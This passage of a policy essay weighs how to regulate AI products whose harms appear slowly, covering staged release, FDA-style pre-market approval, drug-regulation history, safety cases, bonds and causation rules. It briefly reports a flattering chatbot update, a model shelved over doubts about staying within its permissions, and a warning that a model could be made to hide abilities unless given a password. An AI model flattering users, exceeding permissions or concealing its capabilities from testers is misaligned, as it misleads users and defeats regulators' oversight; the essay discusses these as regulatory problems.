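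Gans's argument is strongest for harms that appear quickly. More users make a rare harm easier to find, but they do not speed up a harm that takes ten years to appear. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) model a technology whose effects become known partly through expanding its use and partly through the passage of time. A side effect may stay hidden until enough time has passed. They assume that companies know at least as much as the regulator but give too little weight to harm to others, and that nobody can reverse an expansion.

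An adaptive speed limit provably gives the best guaranteed result in this setting. The regulator caps how far the technology can expand in each period and adjusts the cap as evidence arrives. A company with worrying private information can still expand more slowly than the cap allows, but one that ignores the harm cannot exceed it. The regulator does not need the company's information, but it does need its own estimates of the benefits, the harm and how quickly evidence will appear. The last of these is especially hard to estimate for delayed harm from AI.

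### Releasing in stages

In a staged release, a developer gives a product to a small group first and expands access if no serious problem appears. Suppose the product in the two-period example is irreversible and only use can reveal whether it is harmful. The company first releases it to a tenth of its potential users, and this is enough to reveal the truth. The average result has three parts:

- The company's first group loses 0.2 in the first period, a tenth of the average loss from full release.
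- If the product is safe, everyone uses it in the second period, which is worth 8 on average.
- If it is harmful, a tenth of the users are stuck with it, which costs 0.2 × 0.1 × 50 = 1 on average.

The total is 6.8, compared with −4 for immediate full release and 0 for waiting.

Starting with a small group helps only if that group is likely to reveal a harm. Gans assumes that the chance of discovering a harm equals the share of society using the technology, so release to a tenth of people would have a one in ten chance of revealing it. If no harm appeared, the estimated probability of harm would fall from 20% to about 18%. Full release is worthwhile only if that probability is below about 17%, so the company should not expand, and the trial would have lost 0.4 on average. A service as large as ChatGPT can have a better chance of detecting harm, because a tenth of its users is far more people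 than researchers need to detect many common harms, provided they have a comparison group.

AI developers can also make the first stage reversible by hosting a model for a while before publishing its weights. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes tiers of openness, with decisions based on demonstrated safety and the context of use. A year of hosting could reveal dangerous capabilities and common faults while the developer can still fix them, although testers might miss a rare defect. It would also delay any benefits of open weights by a year.

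Staging fails when the harm takes longer to appear than the stages last. Suppose the harm in the example stays hidden until after the second period. A first period with no visible harm then provides no information. If the company treats it as evidence of safety and expands to everyone, it loses 2.2 on average, instead of the 0.4 it would lose by limiting the release to the first group.

Rapid growth makes this worse. If a company ran four 90-day stages, each ten times as large as the one before, about 90% of its users would have joined in the final 90 days. If harm took three years on average to appear, only 28% of the cases would have appeared by the end of the year, even among the earliest users.

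If each stage of a release lasted several years, delayed harms would have time to appear, but most models would be obsolete before they reached the public. A developer could instead expand access at the usual speed, keep following the first users, and delay the steps that are hardest to reverse. It might publish the weights later, or wait for longer studies before offering a companion feature to children. Organisations that use AI can also preserve their ability to stop using it. A hospital could have its doctors do some examinations without AI every month, so they could still do them if the hospital had to withdraw the tool.

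## Should developers have to prove safety first?

In October 2026 the computer scientist and Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton proposed that AI companies should have to convince a regulator that a product is safe before they release it. He said that drug companies already have to spend around a billion dollars convincing the FDA, and that AI should face at least as high a bar (IT之家, *AI教父”辛顿提议AI行业建立FDA式审批机制*, 2026). This would be a form of pre-market approval in which the developer bears the burden of proof. Supporters and opponents disagree about how much such a rule would cost, and neither can prove what a product will do to people five years from now.

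### The case for approval before release

Developers know more about their models than anyone else, including which tests they ran and which results worried them. If a regulator has to prove danger, the side with less information has to produce the evidence. *Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed proposal for certifying frontier models, argues that requiring approval would give companies a reason to share what they know. DuPont could keep its 1981 blood data in its files for twenty years partly because its permission to sell did not depend on that data.

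Supporters also object to treating uncertainty about a model's risks as a reason to allow its release. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023), which draws on interviews with 20 experts, concludes that general-purpose models are at least as complex as the FDA's highest-risk class of medical devices, and more novel. It accepts that nobody knows their exact risks. For a medical device, that would be a reason for more testing, because the FDA asks for more evidence for riskier and newer products. If developers may release anything that nobody has shown to be dangerous, they keep most of the profit while the public bears the unknown risks.

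The United States first required evidence of safety for new drugs after a disaster in 1937. A company sold a liquid form of a common drug for strep throat after checking only its flavour, appearance and smell. The liquid contained a poisonous chemical used in antifreeze, and more than 100 people died. A simple toxicity test would have revealed the danger, so the case shows the value of requiring tests. It is less informative about slow harm, which such a test could miss.

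Another argument is that companies take tests more seriously when a regulator can refuse the product. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) defines approval regulation as compulsory testing combined with a veto. A company facing a veto tests more because the regulator is harder to satisfy than its own managers. It also has reason to be honest, since the same officials will judge its next product. This incentive to be honest should be strong in AI, where developers replace their models every few months.

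If no one else can veto a release, the developer makes the final decision, as OpenAI did when it launched the flattering GPT-4o update despite some testers' unease. Developers sometimes hold models back themselves. IT之家 reports that OpenAI had shelved its newest model after tests raised doubts about whether it followed instructions and stayed within its permissions. Supporters of approval do not want the public to depend on developers' restraint.

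*Certified Safe* draws on aircraft certification and would require developers to get permission before training a model and again before deploying it. During training, the regulator and the developer would agree on a list of requirements and a test for each. The Ada Lovelace Institute would require approval for the model, and possibly separate approval for high-risk uses, and would fund the regulator through industry fees.

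In *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) proposes compulsory review by either the government's testing centre, CAISI, or private auditors that the government licenses. He warns that a White House could use a government agency to punish companies it dislikes, and that private auditors might approve too much because the developers pay them. He also thinks CAISI would need at least $100 million a year, compared with $15 million now.

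### The case against it

Opponents argue that delay can kill people too. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, a 2026 essay, points out that AI can help doctors spot rare diseases and help hospitals fix weaknesses in their computer systems. Holding back a general-purpose model delays all these uses. The essay adds that officials are blamed when a drug they approved hurts someone, but rarely when people die waiting for a drug, so they tend to be too cautious.

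Officials' bias against approval is likely to be weaker when a product causes slow harm, because its victims can be as hard to identify as the people harmed by delayed approval. Officials fear approving another thalidomide because everyone could see the harm it did. Nobody could say which heart attacks Vioxx had caused, and it would be even harder to tell whose loneliness a chatbot had caused.

The essay also asks what "safe" means, who defines it and how long the proof would take. It warns that requiring approval could amount to an unconstitutional prior restraint, a government order that stops speech before anyone can hear it. It is unsettled how far US law protects a model's output as speech. The objection seems weaker when a regulator tests whether a model can break into computers than when it has to evaluate what a chatbot says, such as whether its conversations are too flattering or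 too intimate. Many suspected slow harms to users would require the second kind of evaluation.

Approval may also favour large companies, which can pay for lawyers and withstand long delays. In a 1990 study, the economist Lacy Glenn Thomas found that FDA regulation greatly reduced research productivity at small drug companies, while the largest ones gained sales because they had fewer competitors. *Certified Safe* considers this a minor problem for frontier AI, because only wealthy companies can train such models anyway. A rule that also covered small companion apps would need lighter requirements for products with few users, as the Ada Lovelace Institute suggests.

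Both supporters and opponents of approval worry about foreign competition. *Certified Safe* supports approval but lists the possible loss of America's lead in AI among the problems that need much more work. An approval law would also apply to foreign models sold in the United States, but it would not stop foreign developers from making progress at home or publishing weights that Americans could download. Strict rules do not always drive an industry elsewhere, however. Carpenter and Ezell note that Europe once had looser drug rules than the United States and later tightened them.

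Londoño worries most about arbitrary power. He expects an approval agency to favour established companies and punish those the government dislikes. Yet he considers the informal American system of 2026 even worse, because the FDA at least has to give technical reasons tied to specific risks, and companies can challenge them. He wants Congress to set clear rules that apply only to significant risks. Sexton supports compulsory review and Londoño opposes FDA-style approval, but both want published rules to replace private negotiations with the White House.

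*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes regulating any company that spends more than a certain amount on AI research, rather than regulating individual models. Regulators would examine how the company manages risk across all its work. One reason the paper gives is that training computation is a poor guide to a model's abilities. OpenAI's o1-mini, for example, was a small model that probably fell below the usual computation thresholds, yet it beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding.

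This approach helps with delayed harm because a company usually lasts longer than its models and can carry out a five-year duty. But a threshold based on research spending would miss a small company that builds a popular companion chatbot on someone else's model. Ball and Ramakrishnan limit their proposal to the risks of the most advanced systems, so other rules would have to cover that company.

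### What drug approval has cost

A regulator can err by approving a harmful product or by keeping a good one from people who need it. Economists have tried to measure the second error for medicines since 1973, when Sam Peltzman studied the 1962 law that required companies to prove that new drugs work. After the law passed, the number of new drugs fell from more than 40 a year to about 16. Peltzman compared this with the number he would have expected from earlier sales and attributed the fall to the law. He estimated that consumers' losses were equivalent to a tax of 5% to 10% on their drug purchases.

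Later research suggests that the law explains only part of the fall. Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas compared the United States with Britain, which had looser rules in the 1960s. During that decade, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and threefold in Britain. If American research would otherwise have followed the British pattern, regulation still cut its productivity roughly in half.

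The law also had benefits that are easy to underestimate. When the FDA reviewed drugs approved before 1962, it found 1,051 of 3,443 products ineffective. Peltzman's estimate may also be a poor guide to the cost of AI proposals, because the law he studied mainly added a requirement to prove effectiveness, while most AI proposals would require only evidence of safety.

Beta blockers, which treat high blood pressure and heart disease, are the essay's main example of deadly delay. The FDA approved one of them, propranolol, three years after it reached Europe, and took years longer to approve it for its most important uses. The essay attributes thousands of deaths a year to such delays. In a well-known estimate of this kind, the pharmacologist William Wardell calculated that another beta blocker, practolol, could save 10,000 American lives a year.

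Britain allowed the beta blocker practolol in 1970, and doctors later found that it could damage the eyes, the skin and the lining of the abdomen, sometimes after years of use. Its manufacturer withdrew it from general use in 1975. The FDA had never approved it, so the caution that kept useful beta blockers from Americans also protected them from practolol. Other beta blockers save lives after heart attacks, and delaying them probably caused deaths, but a fair count has to include the harm that the delay prevented.

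The essay also says a drug takes 10 to 15 years to get from discovery to registration, while an AI model may last only 10 to 15 months. Most of those years go into research and trials. According to *Certified Safe*, the FDA's own review takes 6 to 10 months. A regulator can shorten a review by hiring more staff, but it cannot speed up a trial that has to last five years.

Evidence from the 1990s suggests that faster drug reviews did more good than harm. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge companies fees and hire more reviewers, and approval times fell. Tomas Philipson and colleagues (2008) estimated that earlier access to drugs saved the equivalent of at least 140,000 years of life, compared with a possible loss of at most about 56,000 years from drugs that were later withdrawn. Their comparison omits harm from drugs that stayed on the market, including any slow harm that nobody noticed.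 Carpenter and two colleagues reported in 2008 that drugs approved just before a review deadline had more safety problems later, although FDA staff disputed their data.

### Do frontier models meet the conditions for approval?

Drug approval works partly because of features of the drug industry that other industries may lack. Carpenter and Ezell identified these features and asked in 2024 whether frontier AI shared them. The last column of the table addresses the same question as of late 2026.

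| Condition | Medicines | Frontier models |
|---|---|---|
| An identifiable product | One molecule, which does not change | Partly met, since developers and customers keep modifying models |
| Identifiable companies | A manageable number, known to the regulator | Met for the main developers, but not for everyone who adapts their models |
| Measurable risks | Known side effects, with rates from large trials | Partly met for common harms, but not for catastrophes |
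| Observable testing | Hospitals and outside scientists take part | Mostly unmet, because developers do much of the testing themselves |
| Enforceable rules | Doctors, insurers and police make illegal sales difficult | Met for most hosted models, but not for published weights |

Carpenter and Ezell worry most about the condition that risk be measurable. Toxicologists have decades of data on how drugs damage the liver, but nobody has comparable data on AI catastrophes. Slow harm to users is more like a drug's side effects. Depression, for example, is common, psychologists have standard questionnaires for it, and popular chatbots have enough users for large studies, so the main obstacle is time.

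Hidden testing is an easier problem to fix. A drug company must register its trials on people and submit the results to the regulator, so it cannot easily hide bad results. A law could require the same of AI companies that run experiments on their users.

Officials would also have to check that the developer had tested the same model it planned to sell. Volkswagen fitted 11 million cars with software that reduced emissions only during laboratory tests. *Certified Safe* warns that a developer could similarly make a model hide its abilities unless the user enters a password. Checking for such tricks takes staff. According to Carpenter and Ezell, US agencies employ more than 60,000 bank examiners, while CAISI has about 30 people.

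Carpenter and Ezell conclude that the conditions for effective approval may not exist yet but could develop through simpler rules, such as registration and incident reports. Drug approval took decades to develop. They acknowledge that this gradual approach would fail if a catastrophe came first. Hinton says the situation may become much worse within a year or two, though he calls this speculation. If he is right, a new agency would have to start work before most of these problems were solved. A gradual approach is less dangerous when harm is slow, provided developers start collecting data on users now.

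### How strong would the proof have to be?

A law can put the burden of proof on developers and still set a low standard of proof. It could ask for reasonable evidence that a product is safer than existing ones, which most developers might be able to provide, or for near certainty that it will never hurt anyone, which none could. The essay's question about what "safe" means is therefore an objection to leaving the standard undefined, as Hinton's proposal does.

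Some regulators define safety with a number. US rules for commercial space launches allow at most 0.0001 expected casualties per launch from certain hazards, or one per 10,000 launches. *Certified Safe* expresses doubt that anyone can yet calculate the risks of frontier AI that precisely. Sexton accepts that calling a model safe will be "an assessment, not a scientific fact".

Comparing the two errors helps to decide how strict the standard should be. Suppose that approving a safe product has a benefit of B, and approving a harmful one causes net damage of D. If p is the probability that the product is harmful, approval is worthwhile on average when (1 − p) × B is greater than p × D, which rearranges to p < B/(B + D). With the figures from the earlier staged-release example (B = 10 and D = 50), the limit is again about 17%. If D is 990 instead, the probability has to be below 1%.

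A single standard for all products would be too strict for some and too lax for others. In a 2019 study of drug trials, Leah Isakov, Andrew Lo and Vahid Montazerhodjat calculated how high a chance of approving an ineffective drug regulators should accept. The usual limit is 2.5%. For pancreatic cancer, which is usually fatal and had no good treatment, they put it at 24% to 28%. For prostate cancer, which is less deadly, it was 1.2% to 1.5%. By the same reasoning, an AI regulator could accept weaker evidence for a hosted writing assistant than for an open-weight model that might help someone build a weapon.

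No standard can demand proof that a product causes no slow harm, because even a large test that finds no cases can miss rare harms or those that appear after it ends. Testing for more harms also makes false alarms more likely. If a regulator runs independent tests for 20 harms on a harmless product, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Stricter cut-offs would prevent most false alarms but miss more real harms.

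A company can instead show that any harm is smaller than a stated amount. In 2008, after studies linked a diabetes drug to heart attacks, the FDA told makers of new diabetes drugs to rule out an increase in heart risk of more than 80% before approval. Companies that had not also ruled out an increase of more than 30% had to do so in a trial after approval. The burden stayed with the company, and the standard rose as evidence became easier to collect. The trials were expensive, and in 2020 the FDA proposed dropping the rule because they had not found the increase in heart risk it feared. But one trial found that the drug empagliflozin reduced deaths from heart disease, which nobody would have learned so soon without the rule.

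### Four alternatives to proof of safety

Regulators could ask a developer for a structured safety argument, a monitoring plan, or money set aside for future victims. Courts could also make it easier for those victims to sue. To compare these options, suppose a chatbot has no effect on its users' mental health for five years, then in the sixth year raises the share who have a spell of depression from 5% to 5.5%. Among 10 million users, that would mean 550,000 cases instead of 500,000.

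#### A structured safety argument

In a safety case, a developer divides the claim that its product is safe enough into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. Reviewers can then look for the weakest claim. If an argument rests on ten independent claims, each 95% likely to be true, the chance that all ten are true is only about 60%.

A good safety case would include a claim about long-term effects on users. It could not reveal the depression before it appeared, but reviewers would see that nobody had followed users for longer than, say, a year, and could then ask for a study or limit the release. A poor safety case might leave out long-term effects altogether. In 2006 a British military aircraft, a Nimrod, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. The official review found that the people who prepared its safety case had assumed from the start that the aircraft was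 safe.

#### A monitoring plan

A monitoring plan could detect the depression, but only in the sixth year. As in the earlier example with the same rates, researchers would need about 32,000 users and 32,000 non-users. If a fifth of the remaining participants dropped out each year, only 26% would be left after six years, so researchers would have to start with about 122,000 in each group. They could not assign people to the groups at random unless those people agreed to avoid the chatbot for six years if asked, so they would also have to rule out other differences between the groups as the cause.

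The plan would not protect people who started using the chatbot in the meantime. If 10 million joined each year, 60 million would have used it by the end of the sixth year. Still, without the plan, the harm might go unnoticed for much longer. But developers might finish the study late or never, as drug companies often have.

#### Insurance or a bond

A developer could pay a deposit at release and get it back if no harm appears. To pay $20,000 for each of the 50,000 extra cases, it would need to deposit $1 billion, or $100 per user. If the company borrowed that money at an interest rate five percentage points higher than the deposit earned, the deposit would cost it $50 million a year, or $5 per user. A large company could afford this, but a start-up that offers a free app might not.

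A bond protects victims if the company fails before the harm appears. Johns-Manville, a large asbestos manufacturer, filed for bankruptcy in 1982 because of claims from people who were ill or might become ill. The trust that took over those claims has paid 10% of their value or less since the mid-1990s. Insurance helps only if the policy covers injuries that appear after it ends. Many policies cover only claims made while they are in force, so a developer that was insured at release could have no cover for a claim made in the sixth year.

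The regulator would also have to choose the size of the deposit without knowing the risk. It could avoid part of this problem by using the bond to enforce the monitoring plan. The developer would lose the deposit if it failed to deliver the study on time, whatever the study found.

#### A presumption of causation

Someone who becomes depressed in the sixth year would usually lose in court. The chatbot caused 50,000 of the 550,000 cases, so the chance that it caused any particular one is about 9%. Courts usually require a chance above 50%. If each person sued separately, and none had stronger individual evidence, the company would pay nothing for 50,000 injuries.

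Under a presumption of causation, the company must show that it did not cause the harm. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to adopt a new Product Liability Directive, which covers software and medically recognised psychological harm. Courts will have to presume a causal link if technical or scientific complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant has shown that the link is likely. The time limit for claims is normally 10 years after the product went on sale, but 25 years for injuries that are slow to appear.

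People could therefore still sue over the five-year harm before the deadline, but they would have to show that the company probably caused their illness. A 9% chance probably would not be enough. If courts presumed causation anyway, all 550,000 people could win, and the company would pay for 11 times as many injuries as it caused. Courts could instead award each person 9% of the damages, about $1,800 if a full award were $20,000. The company would then pay the right total, but the people it harmed would receive too little and the others would receive money for an illness it did not cause.

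Courts have already divided responsibility between companies in a similar way. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the plaintiff had developed tumours years after her mother took DES, a synthetic hormone, while pregnant with her. She could not tell which company had made the pills. The California Supreme Court allowed claims against the manufacturers in proportion to their shares of the market. Someone who has used several chatbots over five years would have the same problem. But usage records would be a fairer basis than market share for dividing the cost, because one chatbot may be much more harmful than another, whereas the DES manufacturers had all sold the same drug.
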